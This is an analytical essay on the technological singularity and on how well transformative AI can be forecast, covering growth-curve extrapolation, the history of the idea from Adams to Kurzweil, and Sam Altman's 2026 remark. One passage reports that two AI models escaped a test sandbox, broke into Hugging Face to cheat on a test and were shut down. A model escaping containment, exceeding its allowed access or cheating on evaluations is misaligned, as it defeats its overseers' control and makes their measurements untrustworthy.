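# The technological singularity and the limits of predicting transformative AI

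## What it means to extrapolate to transformative AI

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history, driven by technology, above all by artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. Some writers define it by the speed of change, some by the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and others as a point beyond which nobody can foresee anything. Nearly all forecasts of such a change start from something people can observe today, such as economic growth or the test results of AI systems, and extrapolate to conditions that have never existed. Whether that can work depends a good deal on what the forecast is about.

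### Transformative AI

"Transformative AI" is the standard term for what is being forecast, and its standard definition comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Karnofsky, who ran a grant-making foundation at the time, wanted a term for AI that would matter greatly to the world, whether or not it resembled a human mind. He defined AI as transformative if it brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its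 wages. Or a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance, could be the main driver of such a transition.

Open Philanthropy found that most people new to its definition of transformative AI pictured the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk, which is a smaller change than the foundation meant. To correct them, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than any other on the chart, including those during the Black Death and both world wars.

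Other writers also use "transformative" for smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three levels, all involving "practically irreversible change", which no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources it had. Narrowly transformative AI would change a single domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI, with no qualifier, would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also shift the basic measures of human progress on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to this radical level, which is the one relevant to the singularity.

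*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average, a definition that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats. Statisticians could in principle check whether growth had reached that threshold, but they could not check whether AI's effects were "comparable to the industrial revolution".

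Superintelligence, by contrast, means a mind that far surpasses the best humans at practically all intellectual work. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* entry distinguishes superintelligence, which concerns what an AI system can do, from transformative AI, which concerns its effect on the world. Neither strictly requires the other. An AI system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did while remaining poor at many things people do easily. A superintelligence that was never used outside its laboratory would not transform the world. Test scores are therefore directly relevant to a forecast of superintelligence, but a forecast of transformation also needs an argument about how people will use the systems.

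### Extending a curve and reasoning from a cause

To extrapolate is to predict later values by assuming that a pattern in past data will continue. In its pure form, as the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong describes it in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data* (2001), the forecaster uses only past values of the quantity being predicted. Armstrong illustrates the danger with an example from Mark Twain. The Lower Mississippi had shortened by 242 miles in 176 years, and Twain calculated that in another 742 years it would be a mile and three-quarters long. His arithmetic was fine, but the river had been getting shorter by cutting through the necks of its own bends, which it could not keep doing once it was straight.

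Extrapolation assumes that the process that produced the data will continue. *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) makes this point about the standard statistical methods, whose users assume that the forces behind a trend will keep having the same effect. David Hume examined an earlier, more general form of the assumption, that the future will conform to the past. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* recounts, he argued that logic cannot establish this principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and that experience cannot establish it without presupposing it. His doubt applies equally to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so it cannot explain why AI in particular is hard to forecast. A more useful question is which process produced the data at hand and whether there is some reason to expect it to stop.

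Knowing what drives a trend helps a forecaster judge whether to extend it. Armstrong and Collopy took 126 annual economic and demographic series and judged which way the underlying causes were pushing each one. They then compared a method that carries the recent trend forward with a forecast of no change. Where trend and causes agreed (84 series), extending the trend had about half the error of the no-change forecast. Where they conflicted (20 series), forecasting no change was better, with a median error 18 per cent lower one year ahead and 40 per cent lower six years ahead. Four further data sets gave similar figures. Knowledge of causes mattered more the further ahead the forecast went, which makes sense, though six years is a short horizon and none of these series concerned anything like AI.

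Forecasters can also reason from a cause: they name a mechanism, estimate its strength and derive the path. This can reveal a change in a trend before it appears in the data. Early in an epidemic, case numbers only rise, but a doctor who knows that immunisation is coming, or that the disease will run out of people to infect, expects them to fall eventually. However, the mechanism may be wrong or omit something important. Much of the case for transformative AI is causal in this sense. The idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, is a claim about a feedback loop rather than an extrapolation from past data.

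Another reason not to rely on the trend line alone is that Armstrong ranks the historical record last among four sources of data for forecasting large changes, behind analogous situations, laboratory experiments and field experiments, although he ranks it first for small changes. Transformative AI is about as large a change as anyone has proposed, and nobody can run a field experiment on a civilisation. Besides the record itself, forecasters are left mostly with analogies to earlier revolutions, which Armstrong ranks third. Collopy and Armstrong (1992), in *Expert Opinions About Extrapolation And The Mystery Of The Overlooked Discontinuities*, polled 49 forecasting experts and found strong agreement that sudden breaks in a series matter, though the research literature had largely ignored the subject.

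### Four curves that begin alike

Arguments about the singularity often involve four kinds of growth. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, and exponential growth adds the same percentage. Logistic growth is almost exponential at first but slows as it nears a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises so fast that the curve reaches infinity at a fixed date. The equations are closely related. For example, Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that subtracting a term that starts out tiny turns the exponential equation into the logistic one.

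Suppose four quantities equal 1 today and initially grow at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. One of them follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10.

| Growth | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Logistic | 1.22 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| Exponential | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.4 | 54.6 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.0 | none (infinite at year 10) | none |

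After two years the highest curve is about 4 per cent above the lowest, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. By year five the hyperbola is clearly above the other two, but the exponential and the logistic curve are still within 2 per cent of each other, and they are within 6 per cent in year nine. If the ceiling were 100 instead of 10, they would stay within 5 per cent of each other for twenty years. Early data therefore carry very little information about where a ceiling lies, or whether there is one.

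The difficulty of extrapolating can be seen in data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes half the time. In 2025 it reported that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data. It fitted well, and its steepest point was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. The best time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, so the curve implied a ceiling of a few hours. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours.

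That rules out this particular S-curve, although the newer figure comes from a different and harder set of tasks. It doesn't support the original exponential either, since doubling every seven months from an hour in March 2025 gives only about seven hours by November 2026. An S-curve with a higher ceiling would fit the longer record well. Ge and colleagues had said that data alone could not rule out either shape, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to replace them. Their argument for an S-curve was causal. They modelled progress as the product of two technologies, basic language models and trained reasoning, each with its own S-curve, so growth would stall unless a new breakthrough took over.

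Hyperbolic forecasts need a causal explanation more than other forecasts do, because they extrapolate an acceleration. In eight studies that Armstrong reviewed, adding an acceleration term to a forecast improved its accuracy once and worsened it five times. He notes that none of the studies chose situations where acceleration would be expected to help, so the result counts against a hyperbola supported only by a good fit but doesn't rule out one based on a well-supported feedback loop. Using a hyperbola also doesn't require believing that a real quantity will become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. The claim is that the curve may fit for a while, and that capability could rise enormously even in a short time. Sandberg similarly argues in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that a model can describe current and near-future growth accurately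 and still fail later.

### When, how fast, with what effect, and what then

Whether anyone can predict transformative AI is four separate questions: whether they can predict when the change will come, how fast it will go once it has begun, what it will do to the economy and society, and what the world will be like afterwards. A forecast can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another, yet people often treat them as a single question.

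A forecast of when a transformation will start leaves open how fast it will proceed and how much of the economy it will involve. Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had yet to happen. An observer then could have been right that a transformation was under way and wrong by generations about when ordinary people would feel it. Sandberg adds that a technological takeoff might run on the timescale of computers, human lives or history, and might happen inside one small group or across the whole economy.

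Correctly predicting a technology's capabilities is also not enough to predict its economic effects. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that such a gap is to be expected while an economy reorganises around a new technology. When Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek convened economists in September 2025, they deliberately separated the two questions by asking everyone to assume that transformative AI existed and work out what followed. One participant, Ben Jones, concluded that even with unlimited machine intelligence, progress would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and human adoption.

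The economic data so far are ambiguous in the same way as the early part of the table. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out three paths for the United States, with output in 2030 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. They say the muted effects on employment to date fit both a modest outcome and the very beginning of an extreme one.

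Most details of the world after transformative AI are surely the hardest thing to predict, but some statements about the far future are safer than any about the date. Sandberg notes that the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, since nothing travels faster than light. Growth that depends on physical resources must therefore eventually become slower than exponential, regardless of who is in charge or when they took over. This argument does not cover what life would be like under that limit. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, note that people also confuse whether AI will transform society with whether that would be good or bad. Public debate tends to jump to the second question, which only arises if the answer to the first is yes.

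### Uncertain and unknowable

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the only defensible view of when transformative AI would arrive was a very uncertain one. In the same essay he put the chance of its arriving within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. The two claims are consistent. Someone who thinks it equally likely to arrive in any of the next hundred years is about as uncertain as possible about the date within that century, but must still accept a 20 per cent chance that it arrives in the next twenty years, and so cannot also say that it is nothing to worry about for now.

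The number depends on the range of years over which the uncertainty is spread, so the choice of range needs a justification. Over a thousand years, the same ignorance gives a chance of only 2 per cent. Karnofsky saw this and rejected the step from "I cannot prove that the probability is low" to "the probability is fairly high". He based his estimate partly on expert surveys, which he distrusted, but mainly on long discussions with AI researchers about which problems remained unsolved. He said he would have given a lower figure if that list had looked longer or more varied. Most of those conversations were private, and he admitted that outsiders had little reason to find the figure convincing. It is still a forecast, because evidence could have changed it.

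The claim that nothing can be known is much stronger. It means that no available evidence should shift the odds at all, so the best forecaster does no better than a guesser. There may be good arguments for this on particular questions, for instance if the answer depends on the choices of minds that nobody can simulate, but the claim needs such an argument. Wide disagreement among experts does not establish it, and neither does a run of failed predictions, which may only show that past forecasters were overconfident. Someone who holds that the date of transformative AI is unknowable also has no grounds for planning as though it were distant.

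Writers can also be overconfident that a radical transformation will happen. Fisher and Severini distinguish those who treat it as inevitable from those who, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call it likely if present trends in technology continue and superintelligence is feasible. Stating these conditions lets others investigate whether they hold. The same is true of the three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, who assign them no probabilities. Even without odds, the scenarios show that AI would have to take over nearly half of today's cognitive work by 2030 for output to grow by 15 per cent a year.

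## Where the idea of a technological singularity came from and what it has meant

The idea of a technological singularity began as an extrapolation, and for about sixty years it had little to do with AI. Later writers added the claim that minds smarter than ours would cause it, and then the claim that there was a limit to what anyone could foresee. They mostly kept the word but changed its meaning, so two people can agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about whether a singularity is coming.

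### Acceleration before AI

Henry Adams, an American historian, looked for a law of technological progress in coal statistics. In "A Law of Acceleration" (1904), he estimated that the power people drew from coal had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and he treated this as part of a much longer exponential rise. Fisher and Severini recount that he later extended the law to thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

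That date came from a calculation in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" (1909). Adams supposed that history passes through phases, and that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. If a mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, an electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the same steps led to 2025. The rule can't be a real law, because its results depend on the unit of time. In months, 300 years is 3,600, whose square root is 60, so the electrical phase would last five years instead of 17. Still, many later arguments used the same method. They fit a law to past acceleration, extend it, and read off the date at which it reaches its limit.

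The word "singularity" came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first modern computers. After he died in 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute that recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology. In Ulam's paraphrase, this progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. This one sentence, written from memory about an undated conversation, is the only evidence of what von Neumann thought about a singularity. It includes no date for the singularity and no cause beyond acceleration itself. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) remarked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect.

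Von Neumann's writing supports that reading. In "Can We Survive Technology?", a 1955 article in Fortune, he discussed nuclear energy, automation and deliberate control of the climate. He argued that earlier generations had absorbed new technology by spreading it over more territory, and that the Earth had become too small for that. He expected the resulting crisis to go beyond anything seen before by 1980 and thought that nobody could say how it would end. He was willing to forecast inventions, but he observed that people's first guesses about an invention's social effects are mostly wrong.

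### A machine that designs better machines

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

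Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. His definition does guarantee the first step, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at designing machines. But it doesn't guarantee that later gains stay large. If the first redesign made the machine 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the machine would never be more than about 21 per cent better than at the start. The definition also leaves open how long each redesign in this feedback loop would take. Good needed separate support for his prediction that the first such machine would, more probably than not, be built in the twentieth century.

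Good gave forecasters something different to study than Adams and von Neumann had. Adams needed a long record of progress and a curve to fit to it. Good's argument would apply even if technology had so far advanced slowly and steadily, because the acceleration begins only when machines take over the design work.

### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge linked the word to superhuman intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of Omni as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In that piece, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. According to Fisher and Severini, he was more certain that the singularity would happen than about how it would happen, and he wrote that the technical route could not yet be predicted and was "not important".

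His 1993 essay, for a symposium that NASA sponsored, was more specific. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up";
- large networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that a person using one counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

All but the biological route depended largely on computer hardware, which had improved along what he called an "amazingly steady curve". Mainly for that reason, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

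Vinge argued by analogy that change after that would be very fast. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests each variation in the world. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much faster still would be as far from the human past as people are from other animals. Developments that people had thought were a million years away would then probably arrive within a century.

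This is suggestive, but a forecaster can infer little about the size of the next jump in speed from one earlier jump. In a 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, the economist Robin Hanson objected that most people would accept such changes as possible over a billion years, while Vinge thought them likely within a few years. Vinge had conceded that the transition might be slower. Hanson replied that this made Vinge a reasonable person, but that he still needed an analysis showing that the transition would be fast.

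Vinge called the event a singularity because it was "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw superhuman intelligence as its essence, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. The idea came partly from his work as a novelist. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to base their stories on what technology might really do, could once set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead. By the 1980s, he reported, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable that would arrive soon.

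Vinge still made some predictions about the world after the singularity. He argued that people could not keep a superhuman mind confined, thought human extinction possible, and expected there to be plenty of work for machines of only human ability. He also separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind, and believed that thinking about the strong kind gave the best guesses about what would follow. He therefore discarded most models but kept a few, despite writing that "our models must be discarded".

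Vinge also did not say that the singularity was certain. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than others believed, which would have made the hardware of 1992 up to ten billion times too weak to match a brain. If they were right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design. Computers would then be very powerful but never wake up, and people would probably look back on a golden age that was also the end of progress. But if a singularity was technically possible, he thought it would happen even if every government feared it, because automation gives such a large competitive advantage that someone would pursue it. This argument made his forecast one about people as well as machines, and Fisher and Severini note that the appeal to competition was new in 1993.

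### Kurzweil's datable curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil kept the word "singularity" but dropped the idea that it was a barrier to prediction. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described growth so rapid that it would seem like a break in history. He still expected the growth rate to remain finite and thought a careful observer could date the event decades in advance.

Kurzweil used the "law of accelerating returns", which, as Sandberg sets it out, combines two feedbacks. Each stage of progress produces methods that help create the next, which makes progress exponential. As a process becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Any one technology eventually exhausts its potential and another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Fisher and Severini quote Kurzweil's phrase for this pattern, a "cascade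 of S-curves", each steeper than the one before.

Kurzweil therefore had an answer to the usual objection that exponential growth always reaches a limit. He agreed that each technology has a limit, but claimed that progress across successive technologies has none. His evidence is that replacements have arrived in the past, which gives no particular reason to expect the next one on time. Ge and colleagues' S-curve forecast did not assume a replacement, and fitting a curve to past successes cannot determine whether they or Kurzweil will be right about the next one.

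Kurzweil's curve, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, eventually outgrows any ordinary exponential but has a finite value at every date. Because the mathematics never breaks down, it does not supply a date for the singularity, and Kurzweil set one by choosing a threshold. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting AI to match people at everything by 2029, and people to "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045 by merging with it. He called the second event the singularity. If a quantity doubles every year, it grows a millionfold in twenty years and a billionfold in thirty, so choosing one threshold over the other moves the date by a decade.

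According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil also traced the law from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through life, brains and technology, and then forward to a time when intelligence spreads from Earth and saturates the universe. He called the singularity humanity's "destiny", and many critics accused him of making a religious argument. A more practical problem is that chemistry, natural selection and the semiconductor industry are different processes, and a trend line through all of them doesn't show which one has to continue for the forecast to come true.

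### Sorting the meanings

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge seemed to be making at once. "Verticality" means that technological progress will become extremely fast. "Superintelligence" means that superhuman AI will arrive. "Unpredictability" means that nobody can know what happens afterwards, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. If only the first two claims proved true, Bostrom asked, would that mean there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misunderstood its nature? He thought the question purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would not misunderstand one another.

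These claims are more independent than they look. Vinge, in a reply that Hanson quoted, regarded verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, which is about right. In a simple model that Sandberg describes, human ability stays constant and machine ability rises by the same amount every year, so machines eventually overtake people without their progress ever speeding up. Observers might still experience a sudden leap, because they notice small differences in ability near the human level and overlook much larger ones far below it. Fast progress is also possible without superintelligence. Bostrom thought that advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, would make progress very fast by present standards. He did not expect it to cause a singularity alone, because human designers would still need years to work out what to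 build.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes on the theory of AI, divided thinking about the singularity into three schools and identified a core claim and a strong claim for each.

The core claim of the "accelerating change" school, which he associated with Kurzweil, is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so people who judge by the recent past expect too little change. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

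The core claim of Vinge's "event horizon" school is that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong version is that the future after their creation is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what such a mind will do requires a mind at least as smart.

Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the "intelligence explosion" school. Its core claim is that minds able to improve intelligence create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Intelligence would then rise rapidly to far above the human level before reaching any physical limit.

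He observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Accelerating technology brings smarter minds closer, smarter minds speed up technology, and both make the future stranger. The strong claims conflict when, for example, someone tries to predict something about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, nobody can know what the minds then in charge will do about chips. If the strong explosion claim is true, the curve is much too slow, because it reflects the pace of human engineers and the new engineers would think at the speed of transistors. The explosion and event-horizon claims also conflict with each other, because saying that intelligence will surge until it reaches physical limits predicts a good deal about a supposedly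 unpredictable period.

A smooth, datable curve is compatible with an unknowable future only if the curve stops at the singularity. Vinge stopped his there, relying on the hardware trend up to the creation of superhuman intelligence and on almost no trend after it. Forecasting only totals, such as the world's computing power in 2060, without predicting how anyone will use it, would not extend the curve further. Once superhuman minds decide how many chips to make, a forecast of the number of chips is a forecast of their behaviour. Kurzweil continues his curve through the singularity and out into space, so he has to reject strong unpredictability altogether.

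Sandberg's survey of the literature lists nine meanings of the term, including the three schools, several broader ideas about technology and society, and one that almost nobody defends.

| Meaning | What happens | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Possible without AI |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | One possible cause of accelerating change |
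| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make still smarter systems in a strong feedback loop | A special case of self-improving technology; produces superintelligence if it runs far enough |
| Superintelligence | Minds smarter than people emerge | Possible without an explosion or any acceleration |
| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows anyone to predict the future | Conflicts with any curve that continues past it |
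| Phase transition | A new form of organisation appears, such as a society of posthuman minds | Possible at any speed |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger gains and more instability, then a crisis | Acceleration leads up to it; different dynamics follow |
| Inflexion point | Growth along an S-curve stops speeding up and starts to slow | Conflicts with infinite progress |
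| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast at a finite date | Implies accelerating change |

Some of these definitions are much more useful than others. Yudkowsky complained that many have no premises and no conclusion. His example came from an old FAQ by the Extropians, a futurist group, which defined the singularity as an inflexion point. That definition picks out the moment of fastest growth but gives no reason to think the moment matters. Good's argument is more useful because, whatever its gaps, it has steps that a critic can dispute.

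Unpredictability is also a poor definition because it assumes that people cannot foresee anything beyond superintelligence, when that should be investigated. Bostrom warned in 1998 that this assumption tends to create a mental block, and that anyone truly convinced of it would have no reason to try to bring about a good singularity, since nobody could know what present actions would lead to. He later stopped using the word "singularity" and used more precise terms in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

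### What Sam Altman said in July 2026

Some heads of AI companies have since taken up the word "singularity", which Bostrom dropped. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) collected several examples. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, had spoken of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk had been arguing since January that the singularity had begun. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, preferred "the AI exponential".

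The most widely reported statement came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in an interview with the podcaster Ti Morse (2026), *Sam Altman*, released on 25 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes him as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment." Altman added that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way", that he had waited for it all his life, and that he expected it to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". He did not define the singularity in these remarks. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained it, in the reporter's own words, as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself.

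The timing encouraged people to connect the statement with a security incident that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier. Two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them, had not set their own goals, and could be shut down by OpenAI, which did so. The incident is good evidence that the containment was weak, but much weaker evidence for a singularity in any of the senses above.

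Altman was right if he meant accelerating change, or technology that helps to improve technology, but Adams could have said the same in 1904. By Kurzweil's definition, Altman was almost two decades early, and human intelligence had not multiplied a billionfold. Superintelligence, which would surpass humans at practically all intellectual work, had not arrived either. Musk himself described AI only as "already superhuman at many things".

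Whether the singularity has begun is hardest to judge if the term means an intelligence explosion. Axios reported that frontier models were beginning to automate research, and that Anthropic said its model Claude was already helping to build more powerful AI. But people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, and the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement. To say that an explosion had begun, one would also want an estimate of how much each generation of AI was speeding up or improving the next, and Altman's reported remarks don't include one.

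His statement fits the prediction horizon worst, because a person who thinks that nobody can foresee what lies beyond the singularity has no grounds to expect it to be awesome for the world. It also fits poorly with von Neumann's idea of a point past which human affairs cannot continue as we know them, or with a phase transition to a new kind of society, because companies, courts and governments were still working in recognisable ways. Axios noted that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life. As for the remaining meanings, nobody can confirm an inflexion point until growth has visibly slowed, his optimism does not fit a complexity disaster, and no measured rate of progress had become infinite.

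Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, concluded that Altman was wrong. They held that the term has "a precise meaning", which they took from Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control it. This definition combines several claims that could be true separately, and it leaves out Vinge's biological route. Their first argument was that a language model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. This describes those systems fairly, but Good's argument never required a machine to alter itself while running. A model could continue the cycle of improvement by designing its successor, even if its own settings never changed. Their stronger argument was that people still started and directed every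 round of improvement.

They also denied that there is a single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This counts against the claim that AI had already surpassed human intelligence. Superintelligence could still be a coherent idea, because a system could in principle become better than people at one task after another until it surpassed them at nearly all intellectual tasks.

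The most charitable reading of Altman's remark comes from his own earlier essay, "The Gentle Singularity", of June 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him there as saying that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that the experience so far was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". The essay placed him among those who expect AI's self-improvement to take off slowly. In this view, people live through the singularity, and each new capability soon becomes routine. Someone could sensibly claim in July 2026 to be living through such a period. But as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, every further advance can then count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Without a stated threshold, it is hard to say what would have shown Altman to be mistaken. He did not keep to the claim for long, since in December Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity'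 Is near*, reported him as saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity".

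## Singularities in mathematics and physics, and where the analogy fails

Mathematicians and physicists used the word "singularity" long before anyone applied it to technology. In mathematics it is a point where a function stops being well behaved, and in physics the term usually refers to a feature of black holes. The comparison with a black hole is a weaker reason than people often assume for thinking that nobody can foresee what follows superintelligence. One problem is that it tends to confuse two parts of a black hole, the singularity and the event horizon.

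### Poles and essential singularities

Some singularities are harmless gaps that mathematicians call removable, because filling in one missing value repairs the function. For example, (x² − 1)/(x − 1) gives 0/0 at x = 1 but equals x + 1 everywhere else, so assigning it the value 2 at x = 1 fills the gap.

The function 1/x is 10 at x = 0.1, 1,000 at x = 0.001, and has no value at zero. This is a pole, a singularity near which a function grows without limit. The function still behaves predictably around it. Multiplying 1/x by x gives the constant 1, which shows exactly how fast the function grows near zero, and the formula still gives values on the other side. If a population followed the hyperbola 1/(10 − t), it would be infinite in year 10 and minus one in year 11. Someone with good data from the early years could easily calculate the second figure, but a negative population is meaningless.

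An essential singularity is much wilder. The term comes from complex analysis, the study of functions of numbers x + iy, where i is the square root of −1. The usual example is e^(1/z) at z = 0. As z approaches 0 along the positive real numbers, the function grows without bound, reaching about 22,000 at z = 0.1. Along the negative real numbers it falls towards zero, reaching 0.000045 at z = −0.1. Along the imaginary axis its size stays at 1 while it circles the origin faster and faster. The Casorati–Weierstrass theorem states that in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. For example, e^(1/z) equals 5 whenever 1/z is ln 5 + 2πik for any whole number k, since adding 2πi to an exponent doesn't change the result. With k = 1 the point z lies 0.15 from the origin, and with k = 100 it lies 0.0016 away. The same method produces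 every value except zero arbitrarily close to the singularity.

Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann uses the phrase "essential singularity", which the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in *What is a singularity?* (2014), reads in its technical sense. She thinks von Neumann had a breakdown of predictability in mind. Her example is e^(−1/x). As x falls to zero from above, the function and all its derivatives go to zero. A series expansion reconstructs a function from its derivatives at one point, so it cannot recover this function from its derivatives at zero.

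Her example shows a limit of extrapolation. A quantity that is exactly zero until time 0 and follows e^(−1/t) afterwards is smooth, with no jumps or corners, and reaches about 0.37 by time 1. Yet someone with perfect measurements up to time 0 could not distinguish it from one that stays at zero forever.

Von Neumann may have meant something like this. But "essential" is also an ordinary word for "fundamental", and Ulam was recalling a conversation, so the phrase is weak evidence of what von Neumann meant. The technical reading also fits history only loosely. A function's full range of behavior near an essential singularity appears only when the point is approached from every direction in the complex plane, and history approaches a date from one side. For example, e^(1/x) tends to zero as x approaches zero from the negative numbers.

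### Falling into a black hole

In 1916 the German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild published a solution to the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. The solution describes the empty space around a spherical mass and contains a special distance from the centre, now called the Schwarzschild radius, r_s = 2GM/c², where M is the mass, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) gives this radius as about three kilometres for the Sun and a little under a centimetre for the Earth. In ordinary bodies this radius lies deep inside the matter, where the empty-space solution doesn't apply. But if a body collapses to within its Schwarzschild radius, no force can stop the collapse, and the body becomes a black hole. The surface at that radius is the event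 horizon, and no signal from inside it can reach the outside.

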